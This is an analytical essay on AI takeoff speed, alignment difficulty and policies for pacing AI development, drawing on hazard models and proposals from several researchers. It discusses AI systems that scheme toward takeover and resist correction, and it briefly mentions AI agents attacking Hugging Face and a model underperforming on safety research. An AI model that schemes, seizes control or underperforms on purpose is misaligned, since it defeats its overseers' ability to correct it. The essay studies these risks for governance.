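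### Slow or fast, easy or hard

David Manheim treats alignment difficulty as independent of takeoff speed in *three possibilities about AI alignment which are orthogonal to takeoff speed*. He asks what governance could achieve if takeoff were too fast for governments, companies or individuals to respond. He considers three levels of alignment difficulty, and his answer depends on which is correct.

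- Under alignment by default, ordinary training gives every successful system goals close enough to human values, without any special effort.
- Under prosaic alignment, developers can find methods that work, but systems may be misaligned if nobody makes sure that developers use them.
- Under provable alignment, only a mathematically proven method would work. No such method exists today, and almost all earlier attempts would be dangerous.

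Combining these levels with a slow or fast takeoff gives six cases.

| Difficulty | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment by default | Help people and AI systems cooperate under agreed rules, until AI replaces or improves human institutions | Governance soon becomes irrelevant, because AI replaces or improves the institutions quickly |
| Prosaic alignment | Ensure that every early powerful system goes through reliable alignment procedures | The same task, but with more of the work done before takeoff |
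| Provable alignment | Prevent misaligned systems, perhaps by policing AI development while some of it continues | Prevent them before takeoff, perhaps by monitoring or limiting computing power |

A faster takeoff and harder alignment both make governance before takeoff more important and governance during it less useful. Manheim therefore thinks speed and difficulty can be treated almost as one variable for governance, and the time left until takeoff as another. He recommends some measures in every case, including better computer security at AI companies and monitoring of computing power.

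A commenter objects that takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are correlated, partly because a fast takeoff leaves less time before misaligned competitors appear. Manheim replies that this confuses how hard alignment is with how long people have to solve it. In the notation above, he is saying that a fast takeoff may lower W(T) without raising D.

The commenter accepts that distinction but argues that D is probably higher in a fast takeoff. The commenter attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) the view that AI will at some point reach a core of general intelligence, after which its abilities will apply much more widely. On this view, whatever made the AI accept correction could then suddenly stop working. This shift would make takeoff abrupt and also defeat methods developed on earlier systems. The commenter argues that people should have more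 confidence in prosaic alignment the more gradual they expect progress to be.

The commenter also objects to treating the early arrival of human-level AI and a fast takeoff as unrelated, arguing that anyone who expects human-level AI soon must expect rapid progress towards it, and that rapid progress implies a fast takeoff. Manheim offers two counterexamples. Developers might reach human-level AI quickly but then take years to find a way to superintelligence. Or rising costs might make progress very slow until AGI arrives, after which self-improvement could be almost immediate. The first example shows that rapid progress towards human-level AI is compatible with a slow takeoff, but not how often the two would occur together.

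By the end of the exchange, the commenter is unsure how strong the correlation is and grants that prosaic alignment could still work despite a sudden jump in capability if AI before the jump were already good enough to help with the research. Manheim has doubts about whether AI that capable and a sudden jump would occur together. If the abilities needed for useful alignment research appear only after the jump, developers get the help too late.

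### Whether the pessimistic case needs a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier objects that their argument depends on an intelligence explosion, which the book hardly mentions and does not defend. Progress in neural networks has been continuous so far, and she argues that if it stays continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have more than one chance to get alignment right.

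*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to the review, argues that the book's case does not require an intelligence explosion. The book's scenario is deliberately built around AIs that cannot improve themselves much and become vastly superintelligent only after humanity has lost control. Several of the book's main claims, such as that training produces minds nobody understands and that nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power, would apply equally to AI that took twenty years to develop.

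The reply compares superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. Past experience with spacecraft would be relevant, but people would have only one chance to deflect the asteroid, because failure would kill everyone. Similarly, working with weaker AI gives people practice on a related and probably easier problem, but no experience with a system able to take over. A weaker system might also have no reason to plan a takeover it could not carry out, so the first truly dangerous system could be the first to scheme seriously.

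In a later response, Collier agrees that her description of the intelligence explosion was too extreme, but maintains that the book's scenario makes sense only with "a pretty radical discontinuity between the first AGI and previous systems". That claim is about the gap between one system and the next, not the length of takeoff. The reply makes a similar distinction when it says that progress can be continuous and still very fast.

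The difficulty model can include the argument about a single attempt. Let c be the chance that methods which work on weaker systems also work on the first system able to take over. If c is independent of the rest, the chance of success is c · P(D ≤ W(T)). With D spread from 1 to 10,000, doubling the work from 100 to 200 researcher-years raises the chance of success from 40% to 46% if c is 80%, but only from 5% to 5.75% if c is 10%. Someone who thinks c is low can agree that a slow takeoff is better and still expect it to make little difference.

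*Contra Collier on IABIED* comes close to this position. It favours slowing down and says that studying weaker systems is useful. But it says Yudkowsky probably thinks that present research is insufficient, not irrelevant, and that the problem is so hard that even a decade of smooth progress would end in disaster. In the difficulty model, this means either that D is too large to reach in any likely takeoff or that c is very low. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt to large-scale AI development, which is consistent with thinking that a few more years would not be enough.

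People who expect iteration to work disagree mainly about D and c. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* predicts that each generation of AI will help align the next, as GPT-5 might have helped align GPT-6. Small steps make this easier because the helper is similar to the system it helps align. Continuity is therefore useful even in a fairly fast takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a common-sense reason to expect continuity: anyone who can build an impressive machine could probably have built a slightly less impressive one a little earlier. If that holds for AI, people will see something alarming happening before the situation becomes desperate.

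Small steps do not guarantee that c is high, because methods that restrain a system too weak to escape may fail on one that can escape. Much depends on the gap between the level of capability at which an AI would try to take over and the level at which it could succeed.

If AI systems first try to take over at a capability level well below the one at which they could succeed, developers can catch them and find out which corrections work. If systems become able to take over well before any of them tries, developers can use very capable and cooperative AI for alignment research. The argument that developers get only one attempt at alignment is strongest if the two levels nearly coincide. A slower takeoff puts more months between any two levels, but it adds no useful time if they are the same.

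Both camps can therefore be fairly indifferent to duration. Someone confident in alignment by default thinks even a short takeoff is long enough, while someone who shares the pessimism of Yudkowsky and Soares thinks ten years is too short. Duration matters most to people who are between these views or unsure which is correct. This includes the forecaster who gives 30% to trivial, 30% to out of reach and 40% to the middle range, but even that person gains only 6 points each time the duration doubles.

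### When speed is evidence about difficulty

In the calculations so far, we have assumed that D is independent of T. If the two are correlated, learning that takeoff will be fast gives us evidence about difficulty as well as about the time available. They can be correlated even if speed has no effect on difficulty, because the two may share a cause.

A simple core of intelligence could make takeoff fast and alignment hard. *Foom & Doom 1* expects a new kind of AI to replace today's language models. It suggests that going from seemingly irrelevant early versions to superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, compared with the millions that the scenario *AI 2027* assumes for the same gap. Takeoff would then be extremely sharp even if AI did none of the research, and nobody, inside the company or outside, would have used the new kind of AI before it could take over. Alignment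 researchers would have little chance to test their methods on it.

A core could make takeoff speed evidence of how hard alignment is, even if speed doesn't affect the difficulty. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a core exists. If it does, takeoff has an 80% chance of being fast and alignment has an 80% chance of being hard. If it doesn't, both chances are 20%. Before takeoff starts, the chance that alignment is hard is 50%. It rises to 68% if takeoff turns out to be fast and falls to 32% if takeoff is slow. But if a core exists, alignment has an 80% chance of being hard at either speed, and delaying takeoff by a year would not change that.

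The evidence for a correlation between takeoff speed and alignment difficulty is weak. *Foom & Doom 1* acknowledges that its estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is unusual and very different from the history of language models. The estimate does not apply if developers reach superintelligence by improving language models. The commenter on Manheim's post also notes that people use similar analogies to argue for both fast takeoff and hard alignment. Human abilities grew suddenly on an evolutionary timescale, and humans stopped pursuing what evolution had selected them for. If someone bases their beliefs about both speed and difficulty on this one comparison, the agreement between those beliefs is not independent support for either.

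A simple core could even make alignment easier, if it were simple enough for researchers to understand before anyone built it. The correlation between a simple core and hard alignment depends on people discovering the core by making it work before they have a theory of it, if they ever develop one.

Another common cause would produce the opposite correlation. If research of every kind is hard to speed up, because small experiments give misleading results and theories fail to generalise, AI researchers will take longer to improve capabilities and will need more work to solve alignment. A slow takeoff would then be evidence that alignment is hard. This seems most plausible for alignment methods that resemble capability research, such as training a model on better feedback. It is less plausible for problems without a good test of success, which could remain hard even if capability research is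 easy.

Whether a longer takeoff is good news depends on which effect is larger. In the earlier example, D is between 1 and 10,000 researcher-years and developers complete 100 researcher-years of work, which gives them a 50% chance of success. The table shows what happens if takeoff turns out to be twice as long and developers complete 200 researcher-years, depending on how the required work changes across the whole range.

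| What the longer takeoff implies about the work required | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Half as much, for example because a simple core is less likely | 65% |
| No change | 57.5% |
| Twice as much, for example because all research is harder | 50% |
| Four times as much | 42.5% |

Risk depends only on the ratio of alignment work done to work required. A longer takeoff predicts lower risk if work done increases by a larger factor than work required. If both double, duration does not predict risk, although a longer takeoff would still reduce risk for any given amount of required work.

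A correlation between takeoff speed and alignment difficulty can also change the overall risk for someone who doesn't yet know how fast takeoff will be. Suppose a fast takeoff allows 100 researcher-years of work and a slow one allows 1,000, while alignment requires either 50 or 500. The two speeds are equally likely, and so are the two difficulties. Developers fail only if takeoff is fast and alignment requires 500 researcher-years. The chance of this is 25% if speed and difficulty are independent, 50% if fast takeoffs always come with hard alignment, and zero if they always come with easy alignment.

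With larger requirements, the same correlation has the opposite effect. If alignment requires either 500 or 5,000 researcher-years, developers succeed only if takeoff is slow and alignment requires 500. The chance of failure is 75% if speed and difficulty are independent. It falls to 50% if fast takeoffs always come with hard alignment, because alignment then requires only 500 researcher-years in every slow takeoff. If fast takeoffs always come with easy alignment, failure is certain. Two forecasters can therefore agree about the likely length of takeoff and difficulty of alignment but still disagree about the risk.

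## Where in the takeoff the time falls

Someone could know how long takeoff will last and how hard alignment is without knowing how developers will divide the months between weaker and stronger models. In an 18-month takeoff, they might spend 15 months with models that can do little harm, or only nine. The division affects how much danger people face and how much they learn before the last and most dangerous advances.

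Suppose the state hazard (the danger of having models in operation) is 0.002 a month for models in the lower half of the capability range and 0.05 a month for models in the upper half. An 18-month takeoff with fifteen months in the lower half and three in the upper half has a cumulative hazard of 0.18, or a 16.5% chance of catastrophe. If the takeoff instead spends nine months in each half, the cumulative hazard is 0.468, or a 37.4% chance.

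Suppose building the final system adds a step hazard of 1.5, and each month of research with upper-half models cuts this by 15%. Three such months reduce the step hazard to 0.92, while nine reduce it to 0.35. The takeoff with more time in the upper half is now safer.

| Months in lower half | Months in upper half | Chance of catastrophe from state hazard alone | Chance of catastrophe with the final step hazard |
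|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 16.5% | 66.8% |
| 9 | 9 | 37.4% | 55.8% |
| 8 | 10 | 40.3% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 15 | 53.0% | 58.8% |

Every row describes an 18-month takeoff. The ranking of the first two depends on how productive the research is. If each month in the upper half cut the step hazard by only 4%, those two takeoffs would be about equally dangerous.

### The last three months of an 18-month takeoff

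In Gan's scenario, capability rises slowly for a year and then accelerates. Developers' computing power grows eightfold during takeoff, and the final model does research ten times as fast as the first on the same computing power. Together, these changes make research 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. Developers cross 10% of the capability range by month six and 29% by the end of the first year. They reach the halfway point at month 15.1 and cross the upper half in the remaining three months.

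Those three months also contain three quarters of the danger, but only because Gan assumes that the hazard per unit of capability rises ninefold over the takeoff. The hazard rate starts at 0.0047 a month and ends at 1.20, a rate that would mean a 70% chance of catastrophe in a single month. The capability index has no natural unit, so the position of its halfway point is also a modelling choice.

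Under Gan's equations, the chance of catastrophe depends on the path as well as the duration. At full speed, it is 75%. If developers instead crossed the same range at a steady pace over the same 18 months, with the same rate of safety research, it would be about 98%. They would spend nine months in the upper half instead of three and reach every level before the end with less safety knowledge. The lack of knowledge matters even without the extra exposure, since the steady path would still have about an 85% chance of catastrophe if all the danger came from advances and none from time spent operating models.

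### When an extra month lowers risk

The test for a short pause at the start of takeoff, that research must remove more hazard than waiting adds, applies at any later date too. Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead, m the fraction of it that a month of research removes, and w the state hazard of the model in operation. For a short pause, the condition is

m · A > w

In the opening example, developers who have spent three months in the upper half still face a step hazard of 0.92. One more month would remove 0.14 and add 0.05, so they should take it. After ten months, the remaining step hazard is 0.30, and another month would remove only 0.044 while still adding 0.05.

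The table applies the condition to Gan's scenario. It assumes that safety research keeps its usual share of computing power during the pause and that capability then follows the same path as before, only later.

| Start of pause | Capability range already crossed | Hazard removed per month | Hazard added per month | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0% | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Month 12 | 29% | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
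| Month 15 | 49% | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Month 17 | 75% | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

A later pause reduces risk less because the model in operation is by then more dangerous and less of the danger is still to come. From month 15.9, pausing raises the risk. That cutoff moves to month 16.7 if developers shift the computing power from capability research to safety research, and to month 14.8 if they use it to serve customers.

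### When to launch a superintelligence

Gan traces this condition to earlier models of when to launch a superintelligence. In 2021, Damon Binder published a minimal model in which people wait for safety to improve but risk some other catastrophe in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the model's rule, which is to launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard.

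Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe unrelated to the launch. If a year of research would raise the chance that the system is aligned from 50% to 52%, waiting is worthwhile, because the 4% relative gain exceeds the 1% loss. If the research would raise that chance only from 95% to 95.5%, the relative gain is about 0.5%, so people should launch.

The best length of time to wait depends heavily on the background hazard. If the risk of misalignment starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a background hazard of 0.01 a year justifies waiting about 17 years, until the risk is below 9%. A background hazard of 0.1 a year justifies waiting only about three months. In an AI takeoff, much of the danger of waiting comes from the AI systems already in use, so the background hazard can rise from 0.01 towards 0.1 a year as capability advances.

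In Bostrom's own model, the speed of safety progress changes over time. He assumes moderate progress before AGI exists, when researchers can study only its precursors. Once they have a system they could deploy as AGI, they can examine and test it directly and use it to help with the research. He assumes progress is then very fast for weeks or months, fairly fast for about a year, and back to roughly its earlier rate for several years. After that, only slow fundamental research remains.

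A month after AGI becomes available therefore reduces risk far more than a month before. Suppose, with invented rates, that the risk of misalignment starts at 50%, falls by 10% a year before AGI and falls by 10% a month during the first year after it. Two years of waiting before AGI would reduce the risk to 40.5%, while one year before and one year after would reduce it to 12.7%.

Bostrom summarises the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his cases, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it. In some, it is better to speed up the earlier period so that the faster safety progress begins sooner.

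His model gives better support for where in the takeoff to spend time than for how much time to take. He counts only the interests of people alive today, about one in 40 of whom die of ordinary causes each year. In the model, a successful superintelligence would extend their remaining lives from an average of 40 years to 1,400. Someone who wanted only to minimise alignment risk would leave out ordinary deaths and wait longer.

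In the basic version of Bostrom's model, an AGI that developers have built but not deployed adds no danger of its own. Gan's developers, by contrast, face the state hazard of their latest model throughout a pause. Bostrom also considers that the world might become more dangerous around the time of AGI, through new bioweapons, autonomous drones or a major war. Doubling the death rate at that point makes the best pauses somewhat shorter.

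A further version replaces the fixed launch date with a rule that depends on safety tests. The system's initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% risk has an 80% chance of passing a test, so the tests are better at identifying very dangerous systems than at separating fairly safe ones from moderately dangerous ones. The best policy is to launch sooner after passes and later after failures, so a long delay under that policy would be a sign that the system started out dangerous.

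### Slowing early or slowing late

The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late in takeoff. It argues that going too fast is more dangerous then, and that the smarter AI systems available by that point can do more with the time, including work on alignment and governance. It objects to capping capability research at a constant share of computing power partly because most of the time gained falls at fairly low capability levels. Requiring developers to use older models for AI research instead allows faster progress early and slows it later.

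Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which the computing power for capability research goes to safety research instead. In the main scenario, starting immediately is best. Gan then considers scenarios in which a month of safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, half of early safety knowledge loses its value as capability rises, or both.

| Productivity of safety research by the end of takeoff | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best start | Chance of catastrophe, starting immediately | Chance of catastrophe, best start |
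|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Tripled | All | Month 0 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9.2 | 30.2% | 27.1% |

The dispute between early and late slowing is therefore mainly about whether a month of research with a stronger model produces more lasting protection than a month with a weaker one. The AI Futures Project assumes that it does, but its argument includes no estimate of how much more. Gan assumes the opposite in the main scenario, and finds that even tripled productivity is not enough by itself to justify waiting.

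That last result depends on the length of the pause. A year of intensive safety research at the start removes 89% of later hazard, so more productive research can add little. But under Gan's equations, a short pause with safety research at its usual share, tripled productivity and no loss of knowledge is worth most around month 11, though only about 10% more than at the start. Developers who can pause for only a few weeks therefore have more reason to save that time for later than developers who can pause for a year.

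A longer takeoff also strengthens the case for delaying a pause. In Gan's 36-month variant, with tripled productivity and half the early knowledge lost, the best time to start the pause is month 26. Waiting until then reduces the chance of catastrophe to 25%, compared with 31% for an immediate pause.

The evidence on whether stronger models make safety research more productive is mixed. AI agents did better than human researchers' proposals in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, but GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research in a way its predecessor did not.

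The two sides also differ about what developers do with a dangerous model while they wait. Gan assumes they keep running their latest model, which is why a pause at month 17 is harmful. The AI Futures Project wants companies to withdraw a misaligned model until they have good mitigations. If developers at month 17 went back to their month-12 model, a month of waiting would add about 0.011 to the cumulative hazard under Gan's equations, instead of 0.183, and the pause would lower risk. But this would weaken the case for slowing late, because the withdrawn model could no longer help with the research.

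Even the AI Futures Project sees one advantage in spending more time at low capability. If companies cannot stop rivals from stealing their models or training on their outputs, keeping frontier models less capable for longer gives rivals less to copy.

A cap on the hazard rate can also restrict when a pause can start. Suppose a regulator sets the cap at 0.15 a month in Gan's case with tripled productivity and half the early knowledge lost. A 12-month pause that starts before month 13.5 doesn't produce enough lasting protection to keep the hazard rate under the cap for the final models, and one that starts after month 15.8 comes too late, because the hazard rate has already exceeded the cap. Starting at month 13.5 satisfies the cap but leaves a 31.8% chance of catastrophe. Starting at month 9.2 lowers that chance by nearly five percentage points, but the hazard rate exceeds the cap in the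 final month.

### Smooth progress and sudden jumps

Duration is also a poor measure of continuity, which is how much capability changes from one model to the next. Suppose capability runs from 0 to 100 and a model can take over once it reaches 60. In a smooth 18-month takeoff, developers build a new model every month, each about 5.6 points more capable than the last. The last model too weak to take over has a capability of 55.6, so developers can study something close to the dangerous system. In a 36-month takeoff, capability might rise by one point a month for 35 months and then by 65 points in a single training run. Developers have more time to prepare, but their last model too weak to take over has a capability of 35, which is 25 points below the threshold.

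If the danger of a jump grows with the square of its size, the 36-month takeoff has nearly eight times as much step hazard as the other. In Gan's model, both takeoffs have the same step hazard, and the jump also avoids the state hazard of the levels it skips.

That makes the model understate the risk from jumps. The model also doesn't account for the loss of intermediate systems on which people could have tested their methods. The AI Futures Project treats an unexpected jump as a practical risk, and suggests that companies may need a plan for a training run that produces a more capable model than they expected.

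### Danger outside the measured interval

Takeoff duration leaves out everything before the first milestone. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, earlier than any of the AI Futures Project's median dates for the Automated Coder, the milestone that starts its takeoff. Models from before that milestone probably pose little danger compared with later ones. In Gan's scenario, two more years with a model as dangerous as the first one would raise the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 76%.

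Research before takeoff could make a much larger difference. Gan's model doesn't count this research, whether the Automated Coder arrives early or late. Suppose the Automated Coder came a year later and researchers were as productive in that extra year as they would be during takeoff. The chance of catastrophe would fall to about 39%, ignoring the small danger of the year itself. If they were only a third as productive without the stronger models, it would fall to about 63%. Takeoff would last 18 months in both cases.

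Late safety research matters more if the danger continues after the last milestone. In one of Gan's variants, the final model's state hazard continues after takeoff and falls only as safety research goes on. With the total chance of catastrophe held at 75%, about 83% of the cumulative hazard comes after takeoff. Requiring developers to use older models for AI research, which slows the late stages most, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 30 percentage points in this variant, compared with only 7 in the main scenario.

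A pause at month 17 now lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.079 for each month of waiting, because research done then protects people through all the years that follow. In the main scenario, the same pause raises the hazard by 0.126 a month. An immediate pause still lowers the hazard more, by 0.119 a month, as long as research is equally productive throughout.

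## Why a forecast of slow takeoff differs from a decision to slow down

Takeoff could last five years because AI research is hard, because chips are scarce or because governments make developers slow down. A forecast of a five-year takeoff covers all of these cases, so the risk attached to it is an average over them. A government considering a slowdown needs to know how much slowing down would change the risk in the world it is in. Even if slow takeoffs are less risky on average than fast ones, slowing down could reduce the risk by a different amount or even increase it, because whatever makes takeoff slow may also change the risk in other ways.

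Suppose AI methods are equally likely to be easy or hard to copy. If they are easy to copy, many developers reach the frontier together, nobody pulls far ahead, and takeoff has an 80% chance of being slow. If they are hard to copy, there are few developers and the chance of a slow takeoff is 20%. The table gives invented probabilities of catastrophe.

| Takeoff | Few developers | Many developers | Average over all takeoffs of this speed |
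|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30% | 60% | 36% |
| Slow | 20% | 50% | 44% |

With either number of developers, a slow takeoff is 10 points safer than a fast one. But most slow takeoffs happen in worlds with many developers, so the average slow takeoff is riskier than the average fast one. A forecaster who learns that takeoff will be slow should raise their estimate of the risk from 40% to 44%. A government that can slow takeoff without changing anything else should still do it.

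If competition makes developers rush, having many developers is instead associated with fast takeoff. Suppose takeoff has an 80% chance of being fast with many developers and a 20% chance with few. Slow takeoffs then carry an average risk of 26% and fast ones 54%. Speed causes only 10 points of that 28-point difference, so a government that expected slowing down to reduce risk by all 28 would overestimate the benefit.

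The government may not be able to slow takeoff without changing anything else. If it holds back a few leading developers and others catch up, a fast takeoff with few developers could become a slow one with many, and the risk would rise from 30% to 50%.

### What else changes when takeoff is slow

A fast takeoff might begin and end inside one company, so the outcome would depend on whether that company gets alignment right. A slow takeoff gives governments time to notice which projects look dangerous and step in, but it also gives other companies time to catch up, which means more systems that can go wrong. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three developers and 40% with ten.

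One aligned AI would not necessarily protect people from misaligned ones. If its developers built it to respect human independence, it might not stop anyone from building a misaligned system. People could also make it misaligned later by altering its goals.

During a slow takeoff, companies and public services would come to depend on AI long before it became dangerous, so shutting it down would be expensive. Societies have given up some technologies, but mostly when the harm was visible or when they lost little by stopping. Gradual automation could also cause mass unemployment and political unrest, which would make it harder to predict what kind of government would be in charge by the end of the takeoff.

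People may also become complacent during a slow takeoff. Before the first nuclear test, physicists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and others assessed the dangers of CERN's particle collider before it started up. Both events had a definite start, which set a deadline for checking. A slow takeoff may have no such deadline, and each new model that does no harm makes the next warning sound more alarmist. But AI could also become like nuclear power, which people got used to but still surround with safety measures.

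Suppose a single leap to superhuman AI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a thorough review beforehand would halve that to 15%. If developers instead reach the same level in 20 steps with a 1% chance each, the total chance of a catastrophe is about 18% without reviews, or about 9.5% if a review halves the danger of every step. So if people would review the leap but not the small steps, the leap is safer, at 15% against 18%.

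A deliberate slowdown need not have the same side effects as a naturally slow takeoff. If a government slows AI because voters fear it, complacency seems less likely, at least at first. But dependence on AI could get worse. One way to enforce a pause is to make companies use all their computing power to serve customers, which would put far more AI into everyday use during the pause.

### The case for an early start

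Delaying the start of takeoff might also change its speed. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* offers an interpretation of the reasoning behind OpenAI's strategy in 2023, without fully endorsing that reasoning. On this view, a late, slow takeoff would be safest, but takeoff is less likely to be slow if it starts late.

Slowing down before AGI could make takeoff faster, for two main reasons. In 2023, only a handful of companies were at the frontier, all of them Western, and most openly supported safety work. If AGI came later, more companies would have caught up or split off from existing ones, and an agreement to go slowly would be harder to reach. Developers would also have more computing power by then, and using it all at once could produce sudden jumps in capability. If months during takeoff are more useful than months before it, because people can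 study powerful systems directly, it could make sense to accept an earlier takeoff in exchange for a longer one.

The first reason has become weaker. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US lead over China is only about four to eight months, so Western companies may no longer be able to settle the matter among themselves. If coordination has already become difficult, starting takeoff early helps less than it would have in 2023.

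One commenter on the post guesses that a six-month pause now would take away about three months later, since hardware would keep improving during the pause. If so, the pause is worthwhile only if a later month is worth less than twice as much as a present one. Another commenter thinks time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research as time before it. Together, these guesses imply that the pause loses five times as much as it gains. But they assume that developers are free to use all the new hardware as soon as the pause ends. Rules that limited its use afterwards would preserve some of the later months.

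A third commenter objects that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. In the commenter's view, companies can only choose whether to accelerate, and the effect of accelerating depends on the world they are in. In one imagined world, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, so accelerating lowers the chance of survival from 1% to zero. In another, spare computing power strongly affects progress and alignment is merely tricky, so accelerating raises the chance from 5% to 50%.

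If the two worlds are equally likely, acceleration raises the overall chance of survival from 3% to 25%, and it is the better policy unless the first world is about 98% likely. Both results depend almost entirely on the guess of 50%, for which the comment gives no evidence. If acceleration raised the chance in the second world only from 5% to 5.5%, it would be the worse policy whenever the first world was more than one-third likely.

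### When a pause speeds up what follows

Compute overhang is computing power that builds up during a slowdown and allows faster progress afterwards. People usually cite it as a reason not to pause, but Gan works out a case in which a pause helps only because of overhang.

In this case, safety research achieves nothing, and a full-speed takeoff again lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Developers stop capability research for the first 12 months, then return it to its usual share of their computing power, which has quadrupled by then. The speed of research rises with the square root of computing power, so capability research resumes at twice the speed it would have started at without the pause.

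This advantage shrinks as they catch up with the original schedule. They are 12 months behind when they resume and about five months behind at the end, when they are still crossing capability levels 35% faster than in the full-speed takeoff. The pause changes the cumulative hazard in two ways.

1. While developers wait, the first model adds its state hazard of 0.00235 a month for 12 months, or 0.028 in total.
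2. After they resume, they spend less time at every later level, including the most dangerous ones, which saves 0.201 of state hazard.

Policies that lengthen takeoff can lower or raise the risk of catastrophe. One that extends takeoff from 18 months to 23 leaves step hazard unchanged, because developers still make the same advances. The cumulative hazard therefore falls by 0.173, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.72 percentage points, to 70.3%. A permanent limit on capability research extends takeoff to 30 months and raises the risk to 80.4% if safety research achieves nothing.

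The amount of risk a pause removes depends little on when it starts, but the risk it adds is greater when the model in operation is more dangerous. For a 12-month pause, the two amounts are equal if it starts at month 12.8, and any later start raises the overall risk.

Gan's equations also give the result under other assumptions.

| Policy and assumptions | Change in cumulative hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
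|---|---|---|
| No pause | none | 75% |
| 12-month pause at the start | −0.17 | 70.3% |
| The same pause, but computing power does not grow during it | +0.03 | 75.7% |
| The same pause, but an advance is twice as dangerous at twice the speed | +0.11 | 77.7% |
| 12-month pause starting at month 15 | +0.37 | 82.7% |

The fourth row drops the most important assumption, that an advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If faster advances are more dangerous, catching up after a pause adds step hazard. The benefit of the pause disappears once ζ, the exponent on speed in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard rate, reaches about 1.6.

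The result also requires stronger models to be more dangerous to operate than weaker ones. If all models had the same state hazard, it would not matter at which levels developers spent their time, and a takeoff that ended five months later would add five months of danger.

The 4.72 points also leave out a drawback of overhang, because the calculation sets the value of safety research to zero. If research works, and works best on strong models, crossing the upper levels faster leaves less time for the most useful research. This is the loss that worries people who favour an early takeoff.

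### Proposals for pacing AI

The case for slowing down therefore rests mainly on what people would do with the time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. As Gan summarises it, Amodei argues that slower capability gains could provide a year or two for alignment, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and testing. He also argues that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan accepts this as a reason for optimism but points out that it doesn't give a regulator a number to rely on.

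Amodei expects productive AI assistants to make an extra year valuable. This claim is about a decision to slow down, not about slow takeoffs in general. If takeoff were slow because AI systems were poor at every kind of research, the extra year would come without those assistants.

The AI Futures Project suggests four ways for the US government to pace AI development. It would introduce them roughly in this order, choosing only one of the second and third.

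1. A temporary pause would stop companies from improving their frontier models, for example by making them use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Companies could still prepare training data in advance, and their staff could still find ways to run models more cheaply.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, would leave little for capabilities. Companies would have to publish the safety work, so that anyone who did capability research under that name would be giving it to competitors.
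3. An age limit would allow companies to use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A cap on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, would rely on the judgement of independent assessors.

The group calls pace an "imperfect proxy" for its goals of avoiding existential risk and reaching a flourishing future. The first three options restrict development whether or not a particular advance is dangerous. The fourth would let a company go ahead if it had strong evidence that its next model was safe, but would require it to do more than slow down if the model was dangerous. The group considers this the best option if governments carry it out well, but warns that it is harder to set up and easier for a hostile or incompetent government to misuse.

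Nobody can fix both the pace of development and its risk in advance without knowing how well safety research works. In Gan's scenario, a limit on computing power delays each milestone by the same amount however productive safety research is, but the risk varies. Under a cap on risk, the delay varies instead. It is 12 months if research is as productive as Gan assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A long takeoff under such a cap would be a sign that safety research was going badly.

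Gan also tries ten versions of how safety research might work, adjusting each rule to fit. Minimum shares for customers and safety research lower the chance of catastrophe in every version, by between 15 and 71 percentage points. The effect of the age limit on models ranges from a 12-point increase to a 36-point decrease. The effect of the cap on risk ranges from a 24-point increase to a 74-point decrease, so limiting risk directly does not reliably reduce it.

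A monthly cap is also a weak limit on total risk, because a government that relies on it alone permits more total risk the longer takeoff lasts. Gan's cap allows three companies a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month. If they stayed exactly at the cap, their chance of causing a catastrophe would be 77% over a 30-month takeoff and 95% over 60 months. The total is much lower in Gan's simulations, because companies spend most of takeoff well below the cap.

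According to the AI Futures Project, the age limit slows development most when takeoff would otherwise be fast, because a nine-month-old model is then much weaker than the newest one. People who doubt that AI will accelerate research can support the rule too, since it will change little if they are right. The government would not need to predict how fast takeoff would be.

The group notes that pacing AI development before the Automated Coder mainly postpones that milestone and lengthens takeoff by less. Its members agree that aggressive pacing would be good once AI fully automates coding, but they disagree about starting now. Some consider it clearly good, others neutral or only weakly good. One reason not to wait is that a government planning to act then might change its mind, or might recognise the milestone only after more dangerous ones had passed.

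### Rivals who do not slow down

When takeoff is slow because research is hard, it is probably slow for everyone, whereas a government that decides to slow down can slow only the developers it controls. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped completely. This is longer than the present gap because Chinese developers make much of their progress by using American discoveries and training on the outputs of American models.

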